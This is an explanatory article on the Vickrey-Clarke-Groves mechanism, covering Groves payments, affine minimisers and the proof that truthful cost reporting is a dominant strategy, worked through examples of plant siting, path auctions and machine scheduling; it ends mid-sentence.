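# The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism: truthful reporting from minimising an affine function of reported costs

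## What goes wrong when players report their own costs?

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a method for making one decision on behalf of several parties when each party alone knows what each option would cost it. Every party reports its costs, and the designer picks the option with the smallest total. The designer then pays or charges each party by a formula that makes an honest report its best choice, whatever the others report. A more general version gives some parties' costs more weight than others' and adds to each option's total a fixed amount specific to that option. VCG belongs to mechanism design, a branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people will produce a desired result. Auctions are the textbook application, but the method can also be used to decide whether to build a bridge, or to buy a route through a network whose links belong to different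 owners.

The mechanism is named after the economists William Vickrey, who had the basic idea in 1961, and Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973), who turned it into a general method for public projects. Their result was a surprise, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize. Before 1970 economists generally believed that no scheme could get people to reveal what a public good, such as clean air, was worth to them. Paul Samuelson had explained in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Two of the most natural schemes do fail in this way, as a small model shows.

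### The model

A *designer* must choose exactly one *outcome* $a$ from a fixed list. The *players* are the parties who bear a cost from that choice. Outcome $a$ costs player $i$ the amount $c_i(a)$, its *true cost*, which only player $i$ knows. For every outcome $a$, each player $i$ gives the designer a *reported cost* $r_i(a)$, which need not equal $c_i(a)$. The designer does know each player's *domain*, the set of cost functions that the player could have.

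Money can also change hands. The *payment* $P_i$ is the amount that player $i$ receives, and a negative number means that the player pays. A player's *utility*, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is the payment minus the true cost:

$$u_i = P_i - c_i(a).$$

Economists call such utility quasilinear because it is linear in money. A player who bears a cost of 10 and receives 10 ends up where it started, and each unit of money is worth the same to it, however rich or poor it is. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, presents this as an assumption, though a fairly reasonable one in many circumstances. The model also assumes that each player's cost depends only on that player's own information. It would not fit if town 3 held a geological survey showing that the ground next to town 1 leaks, because town 1's cost would then depend on something town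 3 knows.

A *mechanism* consists of a rule that picks an outcome from the players' reports and a rule that sets payments from those reports. The designer commits to both before anyone reports. The designer loses nothing by simply asking for costs instead of running several rounds of bargaining or bidding. Suppose some elaborate procedure gives every player a strategy that is best for it whatever the others do. The designer could instead ask the players for their costs and carry out each one's best strategy on its behalf. A player who lied would only cause the designer to play a worse strategy on its behalf. This argument, the *revelation principle*, is why the theory can consider only mechanisms in which players report their costs.

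A mechanism is *truthful* if reporting the true cost is a best reply whatever the others report. Write $f$ for the rule that picks the outcome and $r_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except player $i$. Then truthfulness requires, for every player $i$, every true cost $c_i$, every possible lie $r_i$ and every $r_{-i}$, that

$$P_i(c_i, r_{-i}) - c_i\big(f(c_i, r_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; P_i(r_i, r_{-i}) - c_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big).$$

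The left side is the player's utility from honesty, and the right side is the utility from the lie. Both sides measure the cost of the outcome with $c_i$, because a lie can change the outcome and the payment but not what an outcome costs the liar. The inequality is weak, so a lie may do as well as honesty. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, reserve the term "strongly truthful" for mechanisms in which the truth is the only report that is always best.

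A truthful mechanism is also called *strategyproof* or *dominant-strategy incentive compatible*. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other players do, so players in a truthful mechanism don't need to guess what the others will report. They would need to guess correctly if they were relying on a Nash equilibrium, which only requires each player's report to be a best reply to the reports the others actually send.

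### Three towns and a plant

A regional authority, the designer, needs electricity for a region with three towns, which are the players. It can build a power plant at site A, B or C, or import the electricity instead. Importing costs the authority 30 and the towns nothing. For simplicity, building costs the authority nothing, but the plant brings smoke and traffic to the towns. Site A is closest to town 1, B to town 2 and C to town 3, but every town suffers some harm wherever the plant goes. All figures are in the same unit of money.

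| Outcome | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Designer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | **15** |
| Site B | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Site C | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 18 |
| Import | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Site A has the smallest total cost, so it is the *efficient* choice. An authority that knew every cost in the table would build there, but the authority knows only the designer's column, and each town knows only its own. The towns' domains are as wide as they can sensibly be, since a town's cost at each site could be any number from zero upwards, and its cost from importing is zero.

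Real authorities face this problem. Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick (1985), in *The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities*, noted that nobody had managed to site a new off-site disposal facility for hazardous materials in the United States between 1980 and 1983, although most people agreed that the country needed them. Their model covers any number of communities with one possible site in each, and assumes that a plant in one community does no harm to its neighbours. Waehrer (1997), in *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private*, allows for such harm. A community may lie downwind or downstream of a site, or on the road that the lorries take to it, so with five possible sites each community may have five different private costs. The three towns follow Waehrer's model, since each town privately knows a list of costs, one for each site. Waehrer's communities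 share beliefs about how likely various costs are, and truthful reporting has to be a best choice only on average over those beliefs. The standard of truthfulness defined above is stricter, because truthful reporting must be a best choice whatever the others report.

### Asking without paying

In the simplest scheme, the authority asks for costs, builds wherever the reported total is smallest, and pays nobody. If everyone is honest, the plant goes to A and town 1 bears a cost of 10. Town 1 would much prefer B, which costs it only 4, so it reports 14 for A instead of 10 and reports its other costs truthfully. The reported total for A rises to 19, B now has the smallest total at 17, and the plant goes to B. Town 1 saves 6, but the other two towns together bear 13 instead of 5, a loss of 8, so the true total cost rises by 2.

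Town 1 can do better still with a bigger lie. If it reports 31 for every site, each site's total exceeds 30 whatever the other towns report, so the authority imports and town 1 bears no cost. Towns 2 and 3 can do the same, and this report is a best reply to anything the others do, because no outcome costs a town less than zero. The scheme therefore does have a dominant strategy, which is to exaggerate enough to force imports. Three self-interested towns will make the authority spend 30 on a problem it could have solved for 15, and it will have learned nothing from their reports. The matching mistake in an auction is to give the item to the highest bidder for free, which turns the sale into what Roughgarden (2014), in *Lectures Notes on Algorithmic Game Theory*, calls a game of "who can name the highest number".

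Removing imports from the list does not help. Town 1 reports 14 for A, and the plant moves to B. Town 2 would bear a cost of 9 there, so it reports 12 for B. This raises B's total to 20 and moves the plant to C, where town 2 bears only 5. Town 3 would bear 7 at C, so it reports 10 for C, and the plant returns to A. Town 1 then raises its report for A to 16, the plant moves to B again, and the reports keep rising.

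Owners may also misreport costs when tasks are divided among their machines, a problem known as *scheduling*. *On Scheduling Mechanisms Beyond the Worst Case* (2022) studies the version without money, in which an owner misstates its machine's costs to receive less work. Truthful rules exist for this problem, but they sacrifice efficiency. The paper's Mechanism K guarantees only that total cost is at most $(n+1)/2$ times the minimum for $n$ machines, or twice the minimum for three. A more general theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which Nisan proves in his chapter, covers settings where players may rank the outcomes in any order and the rule can reach at least three of them. The only truthful rules without money then let a single player dictate the choice, but payments make other truthful rules possible.

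### Paying back what each town reports

The obvious payment is compensation. The authority again builds where the total reported cost is smallest, but now pays each town the cost it reported for the chosen site, so $P_i = r_i(a)$. An honest town's payment equals its cost, so its utility is zero wherever the authority builds and it has no reason to prefer one site to another.

Town 1 now has a different reason to lie. If it reports 11 for site A instead of 10, the total for A becomes 16, which is still the smallest, so the plant still goes to the right site. The authority pays the town 11 for a cost of 10, and the town gains 1. The town can gain more by also reporting 30 for B and for C, which rules out those sites and leaves importing as the only alternative to A. It can then report 24 for A, which brings the total to 29, and gain 14. The authority pays 29 for a site whose true cost is 15.

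A town cannot lose by padding its figures, provided it never reports less than its true cost, because every payment at least covers that cost. A town that reports honestly never makes a profit. But the best amount to pad depends on the other towns' reports, which a town cannot see when it sends its own. The most Town 1 can report for A and still have A chosen is 30 minus whatever the other two report for A. If they are honest, that limit is 25, and at 26 the authority imports and Town 1's profit disappears. Roughgarden illustrates the difficulty with an auction in which the winner pays its own bid. Suppose the item is worth to you the number of your birth month plus the day, somewhere between 2 and 43, and your one rival is a stranger whose value is set in the same way. Your best bid depends on how the stranger bids, and it may change if you face two strangers instead of one.

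Guesswork of this kind can lead the region to choose the wrong site as well as overpay. Suppose each of the three towns adds 1 to its figure for A. If only one town did this, A would still be chosen. When all three do, the total for A rises from 15 to 18 while B stays at 17, so the plant goes to B at a true cost of 17. No town profits, since they all reported B honestly. Kunreuther and his co-authors worried about both effects in practice. Communities have reason to overstate the compensation they need and to understate what they would pay a neighbour to take the facility. A developer may then be unable to pay the compensation and still offer cheap, safe disposal, and some firms may go back to dumping their waste improperly and risk the fine.

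Without payments, town 1 moves the plant and bears none of the 8 that the move costs its neighbours. With reimbursement, town 1 can raise its own payment by reporting a higher cost, even though the plant stays where it is. To fix both problems, a payment must charge a town for the harm its report does to others, and must not rise with the town's own reported cost when the outcome stays the same. The Groves payment does this by basing each town's payment on the costs that the other players report for the chosen outcome.

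### Costs and values

Most of the economics literature states all of this with the signs reversed. Nisan's chapter gives each player a *value* $v_i(a)$ for each outcome, has the designer maximise the sum of values, and lets $p_i$ stand for the money that the player pays. Work on scheduling and procurement usually keeps to costs, which the designer minimises, and to payments that the players receive. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023), in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, for example, define a machine owner's utility as the payment it gets minus the time its tasks really take. A value is a negative cost, and the translation is mechanical:

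| | Costs | Values |
|---|---|---|
| What player $i$ knows | $c_i(a)$ | $v_i(a) = -c_i(a)$ |
| Money | $P_i$, received by the player | $p_i = -P_i$, paid by the player |
| Utility | $P_i - c_i(a)$ | $v_i(a) - p_i$ |
| Efficient outcome | smallest total cost | largest total value |
| Town 1 at A, B, C, import | 10, 4, 6, 0 | −10, −4, −6, 0 |

The two expressions for utility are equal, so a mechanism that is truthful in one notation is truthful in the other. Some authors, such as Nisan and Ronen, mix the two notations by using values but counting payments as money the player receives. Utility is then the sum $p_i + v_i$, and the owner of a network link that costs 5 to use has a value of −5 for any route through it.

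Benefits count as negative costs. In an example from Kunreuther and his co-authors, one community is 8 dollars worse off with the facility in its own territory and 4 dollars better off with it elsewhere, so its costs are 8 and −4. The designer already knows its own cost of 30 for importing, so that cost doesn't need to be reported. Nisan handles such a cost by adding an extra player, "government", whose value for each outcome is public knowledge. In cost notation, it is a fixed number, an *offset* $g_a$, that the designer adds to the reported total for outcome $a$. Here the offset is 30 for importing and 0 for each site.

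Care is needed only with results that assume values are positive, as they are when people bid for something they want. The towns' values are all zero or negative, and Nisan warns that Clarke's standard payment rule, used unchanged in such a case, would make the players harmed by the decision pay.

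## How are the outcome and the payments computed?

A designer who uses Groves payments first chooses an outcome and then works out the payments. Both steps use numbers that the designer fixes before anyone reports. Every player $i$ has a *weight* $w_i$, a positive number that multiplies its reported costs. The offset $g_a$ of an outcome, such as the 30 for importing, may also be zero or negative. When the reports arrive, the designer calculates the *affine objective* of every outcome,

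$$\sum_i w_i\, r_i(a) + g_a,$$

and chooses an outcome for which it is smallest. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Here the weighted sum of reported costs is the linear part and the offset is the constant. A rule that always chooses in this way is an *affine minimiser*. If two outcomes tie, the designer may choose either.

The designer then pays each player $i$

$$P_i = H_i(r_{-i}) - \frac{1}{w_i}\Big(\sum_{j \ne i} w_j\, r_j(a) + g_a\Big),$$

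where $a$ is now the chosen outcome. The bracket is the affine objective at $a$ with player $i$'s own part left out, so a player receives less when the outcome costs everyone else more. The *free term* $H_i$ can be any function of the other players' reports, including zero, as long as the designer fixes it in advance. It affects how much money changes hands and in which direction.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a conglomerate whose head office coordinates semi-autonomous subunits. The head must find pay rules that lead the subunits' managers to send accurate information and make the best decisions. Nisan and Ronen credit the weighted version to Kevin Roberts (1979).

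Player $i$'s own report does not appear in the formula for $P_i$, so it can change the payment only by changing which outcome the designer chooses. Once the other players have reported, player $i$ therefore faces a fixed list of payments, one for each outcome. Nisan proves that every truthful mechanism has such a list. If two reports led to the same outcome but one brought more money, a player whose true costs matched the worse-paid report would send the other one instead. The reimbursement scheme has no such list, because a town's payment rises with its own report.

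Only the differences between offsets affect the choice. Adding 5 to every offset leaves the ranking of the outcomes unchanged and lowers player $i$'s payment by $5/w_i$, which the designer can give back through $H_i$. Doubling all the weights and offsets changes neither the choice nor the bracketed part of any payment. An infinite offset rules out an outcome, and Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2020), in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, explicitly allow offsets of plus or minus infinity. In the lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments*, the designer can achieve the same effect by restricting the choice to a subset of the outcomes.

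### The three towns with equal weights

In this example, every town has a weight of 1, and importing keeps its offset of 30. If the towns report honestly, the objective is the total cost from the first table. The last three columns below show each town's payment for each outcome, without its free term.

| Outcome | Objective | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | **15** | −5 | −13 | −12 |
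| Site B | 17 | −13 | −8 | −13 |
| Site C | 18 | −12 | −13 | −11 |
| Import | 30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |

The authority builds at A. Town 1's bracket contains the other towns' costs there, 2 and 3, so it receives $H_1 - 5$. Town 2 receives $H_2 - (10 + 3) = H_2 - 13$, and town 3 receives $H_3 - (10 + 2) = H_3 - 12$. If the free terms were all zero, the towns would pay the authority 30 in total and also live with the plant, so a sensible designer would want to choose other values for these terms.

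The offset has to appear in the payments as well as in the objective. Suppose the authority used the 30 to choose the outcome but left it out of the payments. Town 1 would receive $H_1$ and bear no cost if the authority imported. With the plant at A, it would receive $H_1 - 5$ and bear a cost of 10, leaving it 15 worse off. It would therefore go back to reporting 31 for every site, and the authority would import. When the payments include the 30, forcing the authority to import costs town 1 as much as it costs the authority.

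### Counting one town's costs twice

Suppose that town 1 already has a refinery, and the authority decides to count every unit of harm there twice. Town 1 now has weight 2, and the other weights stay at 1. The objectives become

- site A: $2 \times 10 + 2 + 3 = 25$
- site B: $2 \times 4 + 9 + 4 = 21$
- site C: $2 \times 6 + 5 + 7 = 24$
- import: $30$

so the authority builds at B, although A still has the smallest total cost. Town 2 receives $H_2 - (2 \times 4 + 4) = H_2 - 12$, and town 3 receives $H_3 - (2 \times 4 + 9) = H_3 - 17$. The other towns' costs at B add up to 13, and the authority divides this by town 1's weight, so town 1 receives $H_1 - 6.5$.

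The next table compares town 1's position with and without that division. It omits $H_1$, which is the same in every row and so does not affect which outcome the town prefers.

| Outcome | Objective | Payment, undivided | Utility, undivided | Payment, divided by 2 | Utility, divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 25 | −5 | **−15** | −2.5 | −12.5 |
| Site B | **21** | −13 | −17 | −6.5 | **−10.5** |
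| Site C | 24 | −12 | −18 | −6 | −12 |
| Import | 30 | −30 | −30 | −15 | −15 |

Without the division, town 1 would prefer the plant at A, the site closest to it, even though the authority gave the town extra weight to protect it. If the town reports a cost of 7 for A instead of 10, the objective for A falls to $2 \times 7 + 2 + 3 = 19$, below the 21 for B, and the authority builds at A. The town's utility rises by 2, from −17 to −15. Any report below 8 for A would have the same effect.

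The problem arises because the authority and town 1 weigh costs differently. The authority gives a unit of town 1's cost twice the weight of a unit of anyone else's. Under the undivided payment, the town bears its own cost once and is charged in full for the others' costs, so it weighs the two equally. Dividing the bracket by 2 halves the charge for the others' costs, so the town, like the authority, gives its own cost twice the weight of theirs. Each divided utility in the table is minus half the objective, so the outcome with the smallest objective is also the best one for town 1. With the divided payment, reporting 7 for A gives the town a utility of −12.5 instead of −10.5, a loss of 2.

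The weights inside the bracket are needed for a similar reason. If the authority charged town 2 for town 1's cost instead of twice that cost, town 2's utility, apart from its free term, would be $-(10 + 3) - 2 = -15$ at A and $-(4 + 4) - 9 = -17$ at B. Town 2 could then report 14 for B and 7 for C, raising the objective to 26 at both. The authority would build at A, whose objective is 25, and town 2 would gain 2.

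### Buying from the lowest bidder

Three well-known procedures use this formula with particular weights, offsets and free terms. In all of them the players are suppliers, who bear a cost only if the designer uses them. A natural free term for a supplier is the smallest objective value that the designer could reach without that supplier, divided by the supplier's weight. A supplier that the designer doesn't use then receives nothing, because the free term equals the amount subtracted from it.

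Suppose a city needs a bridge repaired and three contractors ask for 40, 55 and 70. The outcomes are the three possible winners, the weights are 1 and the offsets are 0, so the city hires the contractor who asked for 40. Without that contractor the lowest reported cost would be 55, and the other two bear no cost when the winner does the work, so the winner receives $55 - 0 = 55$. The contractor who asked for 55 receives $40 - 40 = 0$. Nisan calls this a reverse auction, and it mirrors Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

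With unequal weights, the winner's payment is a rescaled version of the rival's bid. Nisan and Ronen use this with two machines competing for a task. Suppose the task takes machine 1 12 hours and machine 2 10 hours, and the weights are 1 and 4/3. The weighted times are 12 and 13.3, so the slower machine gets the task and receives 13.3. If machine 1 had reported 15, machine 2 would have got the task and received $15 / (4/3) = 11.25$, the highest time it could have reported without losing the task. Nisan and Ronen pick the favoured machine at random for each task. Lu and Yu (2008), in *An Improved Randomized Truthful Mechanism for Scheduling Unrelated Machines*, refined the scheme by drawing the multiplier at random from four values instead of two. For any fixed multiplier, the rule for a single task is the weighted mechanism.

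### Buying a cheapest path

When a buyer needs a route for a message from $x$ to $y$ through a network of privately owned links, the outcomes are the paths from $x$ to $y$. With equal weights and no offsets, the designer buys the path with the smallest total reported cost. The owner of a link $e$ on that path receives

$$P_e = (\text{cheapest path that avoids } e) - (\text{rest of the chosen path}).$$

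The first part of the payment is the free term, which the owner of link $e$ cannot influence, and the second is the other owners' reported cost. Say the message can travel over two links costing 3 and 4, or over a direct link costing 10. The buyer takes the two-link path. The owner of the link that costs 3 receives $10 - 4 = 6$, and the owner of the other receives $10 - 3 = 7$, so the buyer spends 13 on a path that costs 7. *First-Price Path Auctions* describes the payment as the highest bid with which the link could still have won. The owner of the link that costs 3 could have bid up to 6 before the direct link became the better choice.

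The payment to a link has no upper limit if every path uses that link, because the buyer then has no alternative to compare with. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) reports simulations on random networks, some of which contained such monopolies. The simulations give the buyer a reserve cost $r$ and let it buy nothing if every path costs more than $r$. The first part of the payment becomes the smaller of $r$ and the cost of the cheapest path that avoids $e$. In the example, a reserve of 9 would cut the two payments to 5 and 6. In the general formula, "buy nothing" is one more outcome with an offset of $r$, like importing in the towns' case.

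Computing the payments can take longer than finding the path, because the obvious method searches for the cheapest path once and then again for each link on it, with that link removed. Nisan and Ronen asked whether a faster method exists. Hershberger and Suri's *Vickrey Prices and Shortest Paths* gives one for networks whose links work in both directions. The algorithm first computes every node's distance from $x$ and from $y$. Removing a link $e$ from the chosen path splits the nodes into two groups, one around $x$ and the other around $y$, and any detour must cross between them over another link. The cheapest detour over a crossing link from $u$ to $v$ costs the distance from $x$ to $u$, plus the cost of the link, plus the distance from $v$ to $y$. The algorithm finds the smallest of these sums for each $e$, which gives all the payments in about the time of one ordinary search.

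The speed-up doesn't carry over to networks with one-way links. Hershberger, Suri and Bhosle, in *On the Difficulty of Some Shortest Path Problems*, proved that finding all the detours there can take time proportional to $m\sqrt{n}$, where $m$ is the number of links and $n$ the number of nodes. *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010) puts this at roughly $\sqrt{n}$ searches, and gives a mechanism that needs only one because it uses random numbers to set the payments. The mechanism picks the cheapest path with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. On average over the random draws, no participant can do better than by reporting truthfully.

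### Giving each task to its fastest machine

In the scheduling problem an owner's cost is the time its machine's tasks take, so with equal weights and no offsets the objective is the total working time of all machines. Each task adds to this total separately, so the designer minimises it by giving every task to the machine that reports the shortest time for it. Suppose three machines report these times for three tasks:

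| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **2** | 6 | **1** |
| Machine 2 | 5 | **3** | 4 |
| Machine 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

Machine 1 gets tasks 1 and 3, and machine 2 gets task 2. Without machine 1, the smallest total would be $4 + 3 + 4 = 11$. The other machines work for 3 hours under the chosen allocation, so machine 1 receives $11 - 3 = 8$. Task 2 contributes 3 to both figures, so this payment comes to 4 for each of machine 1's tasks, which is the second-fastest time for each. Machine 2 receives $9 - 3 = 6$, the second-fastest time for task 2, and machine 3 receives $6 - 6 = 0$. Nisan and Ronen call this mechanism MinWork, and point out that it is equivalent to a separate Vickrey auction for each task.

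MinWork minimises total working time, but people who schedule tasks usually want the last machine to finish as early as possible. Suppose each of three tasks takes 59 minutes on machine 1 and 60 minutes on either of the other two machines. MinWork gives all three tasks to machine 1, which finishes after 177 minutes, while giving one task to each machine would take 60. With $n$ machines, MinWork's schedule can take up to $n$ times as long as the best one. As *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) notes, it is now known that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a better factor than $n$.

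### The same rule in the scheduling and auction literature

The term "affine minimiser" comes from work on scheduling. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali (2008), in *A characterization of 2-player mechanisms for scheduling*, define it by positive constants $\lambda_i$, one for each player, and constants $\gamma_a$, one for each allocation, such that "the mechanism selects the allocation a which minimizes" the expression

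$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i t_i + \gamma_a.$$

Here $t_i$ is the list of times that machine $i$ reports, and $a_i$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which tasks allocation $a$ gives it, so $a_i t_i$ adds up the times of those tasks. The translation is direct:

| Scheduling | General rule |
|---|---|
| $\lambda_i$ | weight $w_i$ |
| $\gamma_a$ | offset $g_a$ |
| $a_i t_i$ | reported cost $r_i(a)$ |
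| the $n^m$ ways to give $m$ tasks to $n$ machines | the list of outcomes |

Offsets matter here because they can tie tasks together. Say machine 1 takes 2 hours for task 1 and 6 for task 2, and machine 2 takes 4 and 5. With no offsets, task 1 goes to machine 1 and task 2 to machine 2, for a total of 7. Now suppose that splitting the tasks costs the designer 3, perhaps because someone has to copy data between the machines. The objectives are:

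- both tasks to machine 1: $2 + 6 = 8$
- task 1 to machine 1 and task 2 to machine 2: $2 + 5 + 3 = 10$
- task 2 to machine 1 and task 1 to machine 2: $6 + 4 + 3 = 13$
- both tasks to machine 2: $4 + 5 = 9$

Machine 1 gets both tasks, although machine 2 is faster at task 2. Without machine 1 the smallest objective is 9, so machine 1's price list is 9 for both tasks, $9 - (5 + 3) = 1$ for task 1 alone, and $9 - (4 + 3) = 2$ for task 2 alone. It earns 1 by taking both, and would lose money on either task alone. Unlike in MinWork, the price for the pair is not the sum of the prices for the separate tasks. The best outcome can also be much harder to find. Without offsets the designer can assign each task separately, but if every allocation has its own offset, three machines and twenty tasks give about 3.5 billion objectives to compare.

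In the value notation of auction research, the rule becomes an *affine maximiser*. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) uses a weight $w_i$ for each bidder and a "boost" $\lambda_k$ for each allocation. A boost makes an allocation more likely to win, so it is an offset with the sign reversed. In the scheduling papers, $\lambda$ stands for a weight instead of the allocation's constant. The payment has the same form as the one above, with $1/w_i$ multiplying the whole difference between the free term and the others' part.

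*Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (2026) uses no weights, only a constant for each outcome. If the constants are all equal, this is ordinary VCG over the outcomes on the designer's list. With unequal constants, one of its mechanisms offers each bidder a price list much like machine 1's. A bidder who gets no items pays nothing, a bidder who gets one item pays the rival's value for it plus a fixed amount $d$, and a bidder who gets both pays the sum of the rival's two values. A positive $d$ is therefore a surcharge on buying only one item.

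## Why can no player gain by misreporting?

Under a Groves payment, a player's report affects its utility only through the outcome chosen. The payment makes the player rank outcomes exactly as the designer would if the designer knew the player's true cost, so an honest report leads the designer to choose the outcome the player likes best.

### The proof

Take a player $i$ with true cost $c_i$, and hold the other players' reports fixed, whether or not they are honest. For each outcome $a$, let

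$$T(a) = w_i\, c_i(a) + \sum_{j \ne i} w_j\, r_j(a) + g_a.$$

This is the affine objective with player $i$'s true cost in place of its reported cost. The proof has five steps.

1. If the designer chooses $a$, player $i$'s utility is its payment minus its true cost, $H_i(r_{-i}) - \frac{1}{w_i}\big(\sum_{j \ne i} w_j r_j(a) + g_a\big) - c_i(a)$.
2. Since $c_i(a)$ equals $\frac{1}{w_i}\, w_i c_i(a)$, it can move inside the bracket, and the utility becomes $u_i = H_i(r_{-i}) - T(a)/w_i$.
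3. Player $i$'s report appears in neither $H_i$ nor $T$, and $w_i$ is positive. Player $i$ therefore does best at an outcome where $T$ is smallest.
4. If player $i$ is honest, the objective that the designer computes is $T$ itself. The designer then chooses an outcome $a^*$ with $T(a^*) \le T(a)$ for every outcome $a$.
5. If player $i$ lies, the designer chooses some outcome $a'$ from the same list. The lie costs player $i$ the amount $\big(T(a') - T(a^*)\big)/w_i$, which is never negative.

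Step 4 of the proof requires an exact minimum. If the designer can only approximate the minimum, the mechanism may no longer be truthful, as discussed in a later section.

Groves's 1973 theorem showed only that honesty was best for a manager on average, provided the other managers were honest too. Groves paid each manager the payoff that the head office expected the other subunits to earn, minus a constant, so that each manager's total matched the organisation's expected payoff apart from that constant. Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979) credits the stronger result, that honesty is best whatever the others report, to Groves and Martin Loeb in 1975. Clarke had already proved it for players whose preferences depend on a single number.

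We can check the arithmetic with town 1. Clarke's pivot rule, which the next section explains, gives town 1 a free term of 5 when the other towns report truthfully.

| Outcome | Payment to town 1 | True cost to town 1 | Utility | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0 | 10 | **−10** | **15** |
| Site B | −8 | 4 | −12 | 17 |
| Site C | −7 | 6 | −13 | 18 |
| Import | −25 | 0 | −25 | 30 |

In every row, town 1's utility is 5 minus the total cost. If the town reports 14 for site A, the plant moves to B, the total cost rises from 15 to 17, and the town's utility falls by the same amount, from −10 to −12. Reporting 31 for every site still forces the authority to import, but it now lowers the town's utility by 15.

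Town 1 can't gain by misreporting even if the other towns misreport. Suppose town 2 reports 8 for site A instead of 2. Town 1's free term becomes 11, and its payments are 0 for A, −2 for B, −1 for C and −19 for importing. Its utilities, in the same order, are −10, −6, −7 and −19, so it now prefers B. If it reports its true costs, the totals are 21 for A, 17 for B and 18 for C, and the authority builds at B.

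### A price list for each player

The payment column in the table is town 1's price list. Given these prices, the town would choose site A, which is where the authority builds if the town reports honestly. Brown University's *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025), a set of lecture notes, presents the proof this way, by considering which outcome a bidder would pick if she could choose and noting that an honest report makes the mechanism pick it.

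A designer can also give the player the list of prices and let it choose. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) describes this for a retailer and a supplier who must agree on a plan. The price of each plan is what the retailer loses by accepting it instead of the plan the retailer would choose alone, plus a constant. The supplier picks the plan it prefers at these prices without reporting its costs, and its choice maximises the two firms' combined surplus.

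A mechanism is truthful exactly when it meets two conditions for every player and every set of reports by the others, whether or not it uses Groves payments. First, the player must face a fixed price list, as the previous section showed. Second, Nisan and *Mechanisms with Payments* both require that an honest report lead to an outcome where the listed payment minus the player's true cost is as large as possible.

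The two conditions are enough because a lie can only swap the best entry on the list for another entry on the same list. The second is necessary because a player whose honest report led to a worse entry would gain by sending the report that leads to the best one.

Economists call this the taxation principle. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) uses it to turn the design of a truthful sale to one buyer into the choice of a menu. For an auction of several items, *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) defines a bidder's menu as having a price for every subset of the items, so a menu for twenty items has more than a million prices.

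The idea also applies without money. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) studies the assignment of applicants to institutions, where an applicant's menu is the set of institutions that the other applicants' reports leave open to her. It proposes describing a mechanism to each applicant as first determining her menu and then giving her her favourite institution on it. She can then easily see that honesty is safe, because her report cannot change the menu and an honest report gets her the institution she likes best on it.

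With several players, everyone's favourite choices must also be possible together. *GemNet* (2024), which uses deep learning to design auction menus, calls this condition menu compatibility. For example, if a seller offers one painting to two collectors at 5 each and both value it at 8, both choose to buy, but only one can have it. Groves payments meet the condition automatically. When the towns are honest, each town's utility is its own free term minus the total cost, so all three prefer A to B by 2 and A to importing by 15.

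### What the proof assumes

The proof needs utility to be linear in money, because otherwise step 2 could not move the true cost inside the bracket. Suppose town 1's cost at site A is 14 instead of 10. Honest reports put the plant at B, where the town pays 8 and bears a cost of 4, for a total of 12, which is better than 14 at A. But suppose the town has only 5 and must borrow the other 3, and each unit it borrows ends up costing it 2. Paying 8 then costs it $5 + 2 \times 3 = 11$, and its utility at B is −15. The town does better by reporting 10 for A, which puts the plant there and gives it a utility of −14.

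Risk aversion alone gives a player no reason to misreport. The proof shows that honesty maximises a player's payment minus cost whatever the others report, so it also maximises any increasing function of that amount. Nisan notes that risk matters in randomised mechanisms where honesty is best only on average.

The proof also assumes that a player's cost depends only on its own information. Suppose again that town 3 holds a survey of the ground near town 1, and that a leak at site A would add 10 to town 1's cost there. The authority asks town 3 for the survey and adds 10 to town 1's figure if it shows a leak. The survey does show a leak. If town 3 hands it over, the total for A is 25, the plant goes to B, and town 3's utility is $H_3 - (4 + 9) - 4 = H_3 - 17$. If town 3 says that the ground is sound, the plant goes to A and town 3's utility is $H_3 - (10 + 2) - 3 = H_3 - 15$. Town 3 gains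 2 by lying, and the region bears a cost of 25 instead of 17. Lying helps town 3 because its report affects the figure that the authority uses for town 1's cost, and therefore town 3's own payment.

Groves ruled this out by letting the subunits affect one another only through the head office's decision. He also assumed that the subunits' circumstances were statistically independent, because his argument about averages required it. The proof above doesn't need independence, so a dry summer may raise every town's cost at once, as long as each town knows its own cost.

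The list of outcomes must be fixed before anyone reports. Suppose the authority strikes out any site that a town says would cost it more than 9. Town 1's honest report of 10 removes site A, so the plant goes to B and, with a free term of 5, the town's utility is −12. If it reports 9 instead, site A stays on the list and wins with a total of 14, and the town's utility is −10. Step 4 fails because the honest report removes the outcome that minimises $T$.

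Letting a player remove outcomes doesn't always give it a reason to misreport. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* includes a version in which the supplier names its feasible plans and the retailer then prices only those. The retailer's information determines each price, so a supplier who leaves out a feasible plan only reduces its own options.

The free term must not depend on the player's own report. The reimbursement scheme breaks this rule. Suppose the authority sets every town's free term to the smallest total reported cost, with the town's own report included. The Groves formula then gives

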